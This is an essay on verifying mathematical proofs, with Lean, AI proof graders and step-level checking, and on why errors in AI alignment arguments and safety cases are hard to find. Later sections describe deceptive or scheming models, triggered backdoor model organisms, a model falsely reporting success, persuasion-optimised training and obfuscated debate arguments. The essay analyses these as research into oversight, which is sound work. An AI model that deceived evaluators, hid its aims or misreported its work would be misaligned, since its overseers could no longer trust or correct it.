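Lean's kernel turned out to have bugs in the summer of 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one, found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. The bug did not affect the recommended way of checking possibly dishonest proofs.

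Three days after that fix, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that you always reach 1 if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. The disproof relied on a different bug, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Another user reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour later. DeMillo and Lipton add that Nanoda, a separately written checker, missed the problem too. Agreement between two checkers, like agreement between two human judges, is weaker evidence if both can make the same mistake.

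DeMillo and Lipton overstate how much a Lean user has to trust by including the language model's reasoning, which the kernel never relies on. The remaining risk is also smaller than it sounds, because several kernels written by different programmers can check the same proof, and a false proof would have to pass all of them. This doesn't give absolute certainty, but human graders also miss errors, and their blind spots take more than an hour to fix.

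### The Riemann hypothesis

The *Riemann hypothesis* is an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files totaling about 17 million lines.

The next day, Lean's community certified the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it passed all four of Buzzard's tests:

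| Test | What people and programs did |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Mathlib already contained it, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical. |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof. |

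Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Rubinstein (2026) separately confirmed, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Nobody read the 17 million lines or needed to. The mathematicians in the 2012 eye-tracking study took about 20 seconds a line. At that rate, one person would need about 47 years of full-time work to read them all, though lines of Lean and lines of prose aren't really comparable. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which would still take more than ten weeks to read. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it and that its theorems are identical to the originals.

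DeMillo and Lipton predicted that for truly interesting theorems, the work of refining definitions and assumptions would never end with a proof confirmed as correct. The Riemann hypothesis is a clear counterexample, but it was a favourable case because experts had settled the formal statement before the proof existed. A theorem about newly invented objects would not have that advantage.

Their objection about **utility** is harder to dismiss. Even if the definitions and the software are perfect, they say, a certificate conveys a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". A proof is valuable because readers can use its ideas elsewhere. Alpöge released no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he explained this by saying written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has started a readable account with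 the help of several models. Its second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and still depends on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove.

That single bit is still what a person needs to decide whether to rely on a theorem. Thomas Hales, who led Flyspeck, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that what matters to him is the reliability of mathematics in support of science. A certificate can also make a proof easier to study, because people can simplify the proof without fear of breaking it. Sernau and colleagues cut the Riemann proof to less than a two-hundredth of its length, and the shorter version still passed the kernels' checks.

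Lean can also help with proofs that people already understand. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he uses it with AI to verify and improve his own papers. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) expect that a well-coordinated effort would expand mathematical discovery enormously, but they fear that rushing to formalise everything would do lasting damage.

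### Language models as graders

Most proofs still have no formal version, so some researchers ask language models to grade the prose. Luong, Hwang and colleagues built two graders from Gemini 2.5 Pro for *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). One compared short final answers with the correct ones and accepted only 1 of 275 wrong answers.

The other, ProofAutoGrader, uses a reference solution and marking guidelines to mark whole proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. Its marks correlated well with those of experts, but Luong and colleagues say it can't fully replace the experts, and they used human marks for their main results. A high correlation also doesn't measure how many wrong proofs get through, because a grader can rank proofs well and still be too generous to all of them.

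Several 2025 models had this fault. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking AI-written proofs of 272 university-level problems on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.5 gave marks up to 0.18 higher than the experts did, and Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36 higher. Maverick passed 90.2 per cent of proofs and the experts 67.7 per cent. If both figures cover the same proofs, Maverick must have accepted at least 69 per cent of those that the experts failed. Gonzalez and colleagues found that models sometimes rewarded persuasive language without sound logic, as people do.

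Models from spring 2026 did better when they were given a reference solution. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested three cheap models on the 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench. The table gives error rates calculated from his published figures.

| Grader | Failed proofs that it accepted | Passed proofs that it rejected |
|---|---|---|
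| Gemma-4-31B | 28% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10% | 19% |
| Majority of the three | 16% | 9% |
| All three must accept | 7% | 22% |

The strictest rule accepts about as few bad proofs as the olympiad judges in the Open Proof Corpus probably did, but it also rejects more than a fifth of the good ones. Human graders failed about one in seven of the proofs it accepts. These figures treat the human grades as correct, although Huang and colleagues found critical errors in some proofs from this benchmark that had received full marks. In a smaller comparison, the best cheap models agreed with human verdicts about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did, and GPT-OSS-120B cost less than a fifth of a cent per proof. However, a referee checking a new theorem has no reference solution to give the model, and Grayzel does not claim that his results apply in that case.

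Partial credit is harder for models to judge. In their October 2026 study, Ospanov and colleagues gave 20 models the 48 olympiad solutions with errors planted by hand. None matched the agreement between the two experts, which was 0.76 on a version of kappa that penalises larger score differences more heavily.

### Checking one step at a time

A model that judges a whole proof at once can be misled by rigorous-looking text. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026), a grader of this kind read 21 proofs of First Proof problems and rejected eight of the ten that were wrong. The two wrong proofs it accepted made false claims in areas of mathematics where the model was weak, and their format looked rigorous. Human readers tend to fail in the same way, since style influences them most when they cannot judge the content.

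Sun then made the model write out each step in more detail, listing the facts it took from the proof and giving a citation or a proof for any outside result. The model accepted a proof only if it could complete every step. This version rejected all ten wrong proofs, but the sample is so small that it could still miss as many as a quarter of wrong proofs in general.

It also failed to verify 3 of the 11 correct proofs. In one, specialists would assume that a certain group is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. The model lacked that background and found a real gap that an expert reader would have filled without noticing.

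The computer scientist Leslie Lamport has long recommended a layout that makes human authors do similar work. In a *structured proof*, every step is numbered and has its own shorter proof beneath it, which lists the earlier steps and assumptions used. Authors keep dividing steps until the lowest ones are obvious. In the false proof about continuous functions, the author would have to use line 3 to derive the single *n* that line 5 requires, and would find that it does not follow.

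Lamport once reread a short textbook proof in which he had found an error years before, and it looked correct to him. When he rewrote it as a structured proof, he found the error again within minutes. This is only an anecdote, and a model can produce the same layout without sound reasoning, for example by writing "by step 2" under a claim that step 2 does not support. But even a wrong citation gives a checker a specific inference to test.

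Entrants in the Ramanujan Challenge, held in July and August 2026, were asked to prove formulas involving constants such as π. They submitted 4,802 pages of prose and more than a million lines of code. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) had models summarise the prose and the code separately, list problems in each, compare the two summaries and only then give a verdict. They tested this with Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

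For prose, wrongly accepted proofs fell from 7.1 to 4.9 per cent of all verdicts. Since at least 60.6 per cent of the proofs were faulty, the models accepted between 7 and 12 per cent of the faulty ones before the change and between 5 and 8 per cent after it. The models were also too strict more often, and their overall agreement with the human verdicts fell from 66.2 to 63.3 per cent.

The benefit was larger for code, where false acceptances fell from 23.6 to 11.7 per cent of all verdicts. The human reviewers had also read AI-written summaries, so their verdicts were not fully independent of AI judgement.

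### Errors that people missed

Reviewing a paper with AI can be worthwhile even if the AI misses many errors, because a person can often confirm an objection quickly. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five of them, and he confirmed that they were all real. One was in a paper he had co-written, where a former student had already noticed the same problem. For some of the others, the AI gave a counterexample to a stated theorem, which he can confirm in minutes, whereas checking every proof in a paper could take weeks. He doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

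Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a much larger search in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review, and look for explicit counterexamples to them. The table shows the most serious problem in each paper.

| Result | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
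|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Clear intention, but literally false | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The percentages for major errors correspond to 39 papers in the earlier group and 2 in the later one. If the rate had not changed, a sample of 137 papers would contain about eight with major errors, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be about 1 per cent. Gehrunger writes that each counterexample "was then verified" but does not say whether a person or a model did this. The figures are therefore less reliable than Castillo-Ramirez's five cases, although a counterexample is one of the easiest objections to confirm.

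Because the search could find only theorems that are false as stated, it would also miss an invalid proof of a true theorem, like the one about perfect squares and their divisors. The share of papers with a seriously flawed proof could therefore be well above 6 per cent.

Gehrunger thinks the rate probably fell because some authors had already checked their drafts with AI and corrected them. He also mentions a less welcome possibility, that more of the later papers contain AI-generated arguments, whose errors may be harder for a model to detect. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

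## Why are errors in AI alignment arguments harder to locate?

A proof assistant can check a theorem once somebody has stated it exactly. Arguments about whether an AI system will behave as its developers intend are rarely stated exactly. They are written in ordinary language and mix experimental results with reasoning about what those results mean. People check them mostly by reading and debating them.

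### What alignment arguments look like

The most structured kind of alignment argument is a *safety case*, a term from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given setting. A *threat model* describes how harm could happen, such as a model sabotaging its developers' work unnoticed. Other arguments are about whether a training method will give a model a trait such as honesty or obedience.

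Developers have started to publish such arguments. In 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. According to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, the report's main claim is that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). A post on LessWrong, where many alignment researchers publish, calls the report the first thing like a safety case from a model developer (*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*).

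In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In empirical science they can run another experiment, and in mathematics they can check the derivation. In what he calls *conceptual* research they can do neither, so they have to judge the work by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's theory of relativity took a great deal of conceptual thought, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because people could test its predictions. A safety case is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into a single judgement of risk.

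### Compared with proofs

| Feature | Proof | Alignment argument |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | "Continuous" means the same thing on every line | "Goal", "honest" and "similar" have several meanings, and a writer can slip from one to another |
| Rules of inference | Each step must follow with certainty | Many steps only make the conclusion more likely, and nobody has agreed by how much |
| Counterexamples | One is enough to refute a theorem | One possible scenario rarely refutes a claim that a risk is low |
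| Hypotheses | The theorem lists them | Many are unstated assumptions about models, people and future conditions |
| Agreement about errors | Authors usually give up a claim once someone shows them the flaw | Specialists can disagree for years about whether an objection works |

Real proofs do not always meet the standard in the middle column. Mathematicians disagree about which gaps are acceptable, and the flaw in Kempe's map-colouring argument went unnoticed for eleven years. But when someone pointed out the flaw in Edward Nelson's argument about arithmetic, Nelson withdrew it. Carlsmith quotes a contrasting remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is pessimistic about alignment. Yudkowsky said that people had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or the more optimistic researcher Paul Christiano, and still couldn't tell who was right, even though he thought both of them were honest.

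Counterexamples are less useful against claims about probability. Anthropic's pilot report concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. A critic who describes a way for the model to cause a catastrophe has not contradicted this, because the report allows for some risk. The critic also has to show that the scenario is likely enough to matter, which takes another argument of the same kind.

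Readers of an alignment argument may also be unable to see some of the evidence. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot report, but outside readers of a redacted safety case have to take part of it on trust. By contrast, a reader who doubts a step in a proof has everything the author had except the author's expertise.

### A worked example

The following argument is invented, but each of its steps is familiar from discussions of AI safety.

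1. The model behaved well in every test.
2. The tests resemble the situations it will meet in deployment.
3. The model's goals produce its behaviour.
4. So the model's goals are good.
5. So the model will behave well in deployment.

The word "goals" changes meaning during the argument. In line 3 it can stand for whatever inside the model produces its behaviour, so the line is true of any model almost by definition. In this weak sense, line 4 means only that whatever produced the behaviour in the tests produced good behaviour there. That follows from the earlier lines, but it implies nothing about other situations.

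Line 5 needs a stronger sense, in which goals are aims that stay the same when the situation changes. Good behaviour in tests cannot establish that a model's goals are good in this sense, because quite different aims can lead to the same test results:

| What the model aims at | In tests, where a grader reads every answer | In deployment, when nobody is checking |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the user | Helps | Helps |
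| Getting the grader's approval | Helps | May do careless or dishonest work |
| Helping until it is safe to do something else | Helps | Does something else |

Suppose that a model will meet 20 kinds of situation, that it behaves either well or badly in each, and that the tests cover 15 of them. A perfect test record leaves the model's behaviour in the other five undecided. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of good and bad behaviour across those five, and only one of them is good behaviour in all five. The combinations are not equally likely, and good behaviour in the 15 tested kinds may be strong evidence about the rest. A serious safety case would need to include an explanation of why it is, and lines 3 and 4 appear to include one but contain no reason.

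Better tests would narrow the possibilities, but some situations are too dangerous to test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that researchers cannot put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to measure *proxies* instead, such as the model's answers in an honesty test, and then judge how strongly a good result indicates alignment. Bowkis and colleagues call this a *fuzzy* task, meaning one without clear criteria for success, in contrast to *crisp* tasks such as proving a theorem.

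### Two reviewers and two faults

A careful reviewer might place the error at line 4, because many different goals fit the same test results. Another might place it at line 2, reasoning that if the tests resembled deployment in every way that affects behaviour, the model would behave well in deployment whatever its goals were. The conclusion is unreliable because somebody was watching the model during the tests, which is at least one difference that affects behaviour.

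Both reviewers are right, given how they read the words, but the author can answer each of them. The author can tell the reviewer who objects to line 4 that "goals" just means tendencies shown in the tests, which makes line 4 true but moves the fault to line 5. The author can tell the other reviewer, who objects to line 2, that "resemble" only means that users will make the same kinds of request. Line 2 is then true, but it no longer supports the conclusion without line 4. The author can keep answering objections this way for some time, because each clarification makes one line true and leaves another without support.

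A critic can refute the conclusion of the false proof about continuous functions just by writing down *x*ⁿ. Anyone can check this counterexample, and the author cannot answer it by redefining "continuous", because the word's meaning was fixed before the argument began. The conclusion is false even if readers disagree about whether the error is in line 3 or line 5 of the proof.

The nearest equivalent to *x*ⁿ for the safety argument is a model that passes every test and then misbehaves. Researchers can build one deliberately by training a model to behave badly only when it sees a certain signal. Such a model, called a *model organism*, would prove that lines 1 to 3 do not guarantee line 5. The author can still reply that nobody trained the model in question that way, and the reviewers must again argue about what is likely. If the deployed model misbehaves, that settles the matter, but too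 late for the safety case to be useful.

### How consistently people judge conceptual arguments

The case that errors in alignment arguments are harder to locate rests so far on an invented example and a comparison with mathematics. No one seems to have published an experiment measuring how many planted errors specialists find in such arguments.

The closest data are ratings of objections that someone else had already made. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of texts on AI safety, decision theory, ethics, politics and other subjects. Six raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored critiques from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity and correctness, and gave each an overall score.

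One of the texts shows that people can agree about where a conceptual argument goes wrong. It tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. According to another, premise 2 is the disguised moral claim, since it implies that Bertie ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks he ought to do. The same raters gave that critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, wrongly accepted the first critique and gave it 0.9.

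The argument about Bertie is only three lines long and close to formal logic. To measure agreement more widely, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 critiques and two others rate some of them. The raters worked separately, then discussed their differences in seven or eight hours of meetings. The table shows how far ratings were from the average of everyone's final ratings. The overall mark makes up half the weight of this measure.

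| Ratings | Average distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Each rater, before discussion | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Each rater, after discussion | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 |

The raters agreed more closely than the table of features would suggest. They even agreed closely about the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. Many of their early differences probably came from oversights. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.12 to 0.08. Most disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus also arose because one judge had missed something.

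These figures call for caution. The average includes each rater's own final ratings, which pulls the numbers down. Hours of discussion can also lead raters to agree for social reasons, although Cooper and colleagues told them to change a rating only in response to an argument. The paper does not report agreement on the AI safety texts separately. Most importantly, the raters had a critique to show them where to look, while the reviewer of a safety case has to find the weak point unaided.

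Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. The first was about a critique that compares a person born without legs to a person whose government removed them, to show that natural misfortune can also limit freedom. The four raters scored its strength from 0.30 to 0.83 because they differed on how compelling the comparison was. The second was about whether the original text had already allowed for the objection. In the third, the raters read the text differently and still found each other's readings implausible.

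Differences of interpretation were perhaps the biggest source of persistent disagreement in the dataset, and they affected which claim raters thought a critique had attacked. Raters score how *central* the attacked claim is to the text and how *strongly* the critique refutes it. Suppose a critic says that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails an extremely important test, and it does fail the test but the test is unimportant. One rater may decide that the critique does little damage to a central claim, while another may decide that it completely refutes a minor one.

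Cooper and colleagues found that raters often disagreed about whether an objection weakly refuted a central claim or strongly refuted a minor one. The disagreement was so common that they stopped trying to settle it and compared only the product of the two scores, one for the claim's centrality and one for the strength of the refutation. A weak refutation of a central claim (0.9 × 0.2) and a strong refutation of a minor claim (0.2 × 0.9) both score 0.18. Raters can therefore agree on how much an objection damages an argument without agreeing on which part it damages, like the two reviewers of the safety argument.

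Raters also found it hard to decide how much credit to give a vague critique when they could see a good objection that the text had not quite made. This happened particularly often with AI-written critiques, because they sometimes made a correct point and followed it with sentences that showed a misunderstanding of it. Readers of proofs supply missing warrants in the same way, but in mathematics they can at least check whether those warrants are true.

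### Reviews of real safety arguments

Outside reviewers do find faults in safety arguments. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report with an argument about the risks of AI automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that the argument overlooks the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely. It also questions evidence from a survey, citing METR's earlier work on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

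The overlooked possibility is an omission, like the missing case in a proof about all real numbers. In the experiment with planted errors in moral reasoning, readers noticed omissions far less often than contradictions. It's reasonable to expect the same of safety cases, but nobody has measured it. A mathematician can often prove that a list of cases is complete (every real number, for example, is either below 1 or not). No such proof exists for a list of ways AI might cause harm, so METR's reviewers had to think of the missing case themselves and can't know whether there are others.

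Reviewers and authors sometimes still disagree after a review. METR and an internal Anthropic team both reviewed the 2025 pilot report. Anthropic says that the report's writers largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and that more time and discussion could have resolved some of the differences. The company published the report without waiting for consensus on "potentially thorny empirical and conceptual questions". A mathematics journal would normally hold a paper back until the referee was satisfied.

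Older industries have had similar trouble. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and concluded that logical fallacies were frequent in them. Three cases are too few to give a general rate, but they involved ordinary engineered systems, whose behaviour people understand much better than that of language models. The difficulty therefore comes partly from the form of the argument, not only from its subject.

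### When AI writes the argument

Developers want AI to do a growing share of alignment research, including some safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this work will contain errors that reviewers miss, even if the models are not trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that people do not notice, as happened when Wen and colleagues trained models on human feedback. Another is that models make mistakes no person would think to look for. For example, a model might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test that it is being evaluated. The results would look fine to a reviewer who read only the write-up.

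Their most distinctive point is about combining evidence, and an example with invented numbers shows how much a shared assumption can matter. In the example, a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe model passes every study, and an unsafe one passes each study with probability 1/3. If the model passes ten independent studies, the chance that it is unsafe is about 1 in 59,000. That chance rises to about 9 per cent if all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how models work, the assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and every model passes when it is false.

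Each study may be sound and state its assumption openly. The error appears only when somebody multiplies the results as if they were independent, so a reviewer who checks the studies one at a time will not find it. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to make this worse, because copies of one model share their training and blind spots, and because they can produce far more studies than people can read. They argue for this prediction but have not tested it experimentally. They cite evidence that current models mislead people, but it comes mainly from tasks with clear answers. For instance, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of attempts when OpenAI gave it impossible coding tasks.

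LessWrong has practical experience with AI-assisted arguments. Its earlier rules, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, barred first-time authors from submitting any AI-written text. Established users could use AI as an assistant, but the guideline was to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, and they had to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand. In early 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* tightened enforcement. Authors must now put text that a model has written or substantially revised in labeled blocks, and software rejects posts that look too much like unlabeled AI writing.

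The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author may reread the sentence and realize that a model wrote it and that they don't believe it. The policy also warns that AI editing often adds qualifiers and swaps words in ways that change the meaning, and that authors miss these changes because they skim the prose. In the worked example, an editor could introduce the central fault by replacing "tendencies" with "goals" in one line to avoid repetition.

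One user suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a text as if they had written it themselves. A moderator replied that people are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true, and that even highly rated users get it wrong too often. This is the forum's most relevant observation because it concerns authors who had read and edited the text and thought they agreed with it. However, it is an impression from people who see many submissions, and no measured error rate supports it.

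The rejections are weak evidence of faulty reasoning, because the software detects style. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, said he had substantial help from AI with four of his widely read posts. All four scored zero on the site's detector, and the moderators had no objection to them. A flawed argument in a natural human style would presumably score zero as well.

### What experiments can check

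Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research is no harder to evaluate than ordinary science, and that people evaluate ordinary science fairly well. If a team reports that a training method makes a model less likely to cheat, others can repeat the experiment, try the method on another model and test the predictions of the team's explanation. He is cautiously optimistic that such work will be enough to build AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as top human experts, without major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

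Experiments are a good check for many alignment papers and for parts of the worked example. Other researchers can rerun the tests in line 1 and look for differences between the tests and deployment, which bears on line 2. But repeating an experiment only shows that the result is stable, while the argument depends on what the result means. A model that aims at the grader's approval will pass the tests every time.

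Bowkis and colleagues add that even experiments that seem clear-cut involve judgement calls, such as which bad behaviours to look for and how to interpret what a model did. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual for similar reasons, though he notes that nuclear and aerospace safety cases are too.

A question can also change from one kind to the other. Carlsmith observes that researchers can now test some ideas about deceptive models that were purely theoretical a few years ago. If researchers learned to read a model's aims reliably from its internal workings, line 4 would become an empirical claim, and reviewers could check it without inferring goals from behaviour.

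The remaining disagreement is about whether alignment research can recover from reviewers' mistakes as other sciences have. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the *luminiferous aether*, a substance supposed to carry light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show that a science can recover from bad judgement if its experiments continue. They doubt that alignment research can rely on the same process, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. This worry applies mainly to future systems. They say misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, so developers can still learn from many of their mistakes.

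## Is judging an alignment argument easier than producing one?

AI companies hope to hand much of their alignment research to AI, with people supervising it. This works only if people can tell good research from bad, and it saves effort only if judging research takes less work than producing it. Alignment researchers have long disagreed about whether judging is easier.

### The case that evaluation is easier

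Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Leike's plan for alignment relied on this principle. He wanted to build a model good enough to do alignment research, have people evaluate its work with help from other models, and discard whatever they could not evaluate rigorously.

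Of his examples, peer review is the closest to alignment. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept a paper. Much of that agreement could be due to chance. If a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be about 0.39, close to the 0.40 for mathematicians grading research-level proofs in IMProofBench. Two committees can also agree to accept a paper that is wrong.

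Leike accepts that the principle has exceptions, particularly when someone is trying to deceive the evaluator. For example, a malicious model could plant a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers were also afraid to run suspicious code, rewriting it might be easier than finding the flaw.

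He also argues that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, a person who solved the problem would be unable to convince anyone else. That would be bad for human research too, but it isn't a reason to think evaluation is easy. Eliezer Yudkowsky seems to think the field is already in this position, since he complains that people spent ten years unable to decide between him and Paul Christiano.

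### Programs that stop

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the belief that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one rests on a biased selection of examples. Computer scientists often think of problems in a class called NP, such as solving equations, where finding a solution can be much harder than checking one. These examples are biased because a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check.

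Wentworth's counterexample is the question of whether a program ever stops running. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints "hello", but Turing proved that no method of checking whether a program stops works for every program.

The main reply in the comments is that a customer doesn't have to accept every program. If a program stops only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, the customer can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for a program that seems simple but isn't. The commenter agreed that checking whether arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, but argued that other AI systems could search for the flaws, which people can usually confirm quickly once somebody points them out. The commenter had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking malicious code and thought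 laypeople could easily recognise the tricks once they were explained.

Wentworth was not convinced, because he thought people would mostly fail to notice flaws that nobody could explain to them. He added that juries are unreliable even though each side's lawyer points out the other's mistakes. The commenter replied that in software, at least, someone can settle the question by carrying out the attack.

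Both could be right, because they are discussing different claims. A single example shows that a program has a security hole, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every possible attack. Another commenter pointed out that fixing reported problems one after another never shows that none remain. A safety case has to support the claim that flaws are absent, so a reviewer needs some reason to believe that the search would have found any that existed.

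Wentworth still disagreed with Christiano about this in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). His best guess was that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, which would make delegation "fundamentally viable in some deep, general sense".

### Rewarding what persuades

Developers train a model to produce work that evaluators rate highly. Yudkowsky objects that if the evaluators can't tell a sound alignment proposal from an unsound one, they will give high ratings to whatever persuades them. Training will then make the model more persuasive whether or not its proposals work, and a more capable model will be better at finding what persuades evaluators.

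Experiments support the part of this argument about training. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on human approval, people accepted more of its wrong answers, but the model did not become more accurate. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar result for models trained on their own verdicts, with no correct answers to check them against.

The premise that evaluators can't tell good work from bad is weaker. The raters in Cooper and colleagues' study agreed fairly closely about the quality of objections to conceptual arguments, so their judgements were not arbitrary. Leike replies that an imperfect measure can be useful until a model learns to exploit it. He accepts that models will eventually learn to fool human evaluators, so developers would have to notice when that happens and find a better measure.

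Leike now works at Anthropic and has become more optimistic overall, though more specific about what remains unsolved. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that human researchers will be able to read and understand the work of an AI alignment researcher of about human ability, because alignment is their own field. He also lists areas where they can measure progress, for example by having one model try to provoke another into misbehaving. However, he reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which he says include automated alignment research, despite a good deal of research on them in 2025. He expects that many current methods will no longer work the same way once people can't understand what models are doing.

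### Obfuscated arguments

If people can confirm a flaw once somebody points it out, one model could look for flaws in another's work. This is the idea behind *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers. When one challenges a claim, the other breaks it into smaller claims, and they continue until the dispute is simple enough for a person to judge. In theory, the judge can settle questions far too complicated to check alone. But the proof of this assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which lets an honest debater always find the false claim.

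*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what can happen when that assumption fails. Someone might know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing which claim is false. For example, suppose a dishonest debater says 8,051 is prime. If it were, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8,051 would leave a remainder of 1, by Fermat's little theorem. The remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal its factors.

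With a number this small, the honest debater can easily find the factor 83. With RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography, a similar test takes a computer moments, but nobody has published the factors. The dishonest debater can exploit this:

1. Any number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root.
2. RSA-2048 has no factor between 2 and some number *X*.
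3. It has no factor between *X* and its square root.
4. So RSA-2048 is prime.

The honest debater knows that line 2 or line 3 is false but can't say which without finding a factor. Whichever line the honest debater challenges, the dishonest one can split that line's range in two and repeat the argument.

The same trick works for any false statement *F*. The dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that nobody in the debate can settle, and claims both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". If *A* is true, the second claim is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false, and the second is true because a false statement implies anything. Either way, exactly one claim is false, but nobody in the debate can tell which. The dishonest debater can then defend each claim with two more in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and only one is false, so a judge who checks a random claim will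 almost always find it correct.

A judge who rejected every long argument of this kind would also reject correct ones. A dishonest debater can say of a correct argument, "There is a mistake somewhere, but I can't tell you where". Whether or not the argument is flawed, the judge then sees a long argument, no visible error, and two debaters who disagree about how likely a hidden error is.

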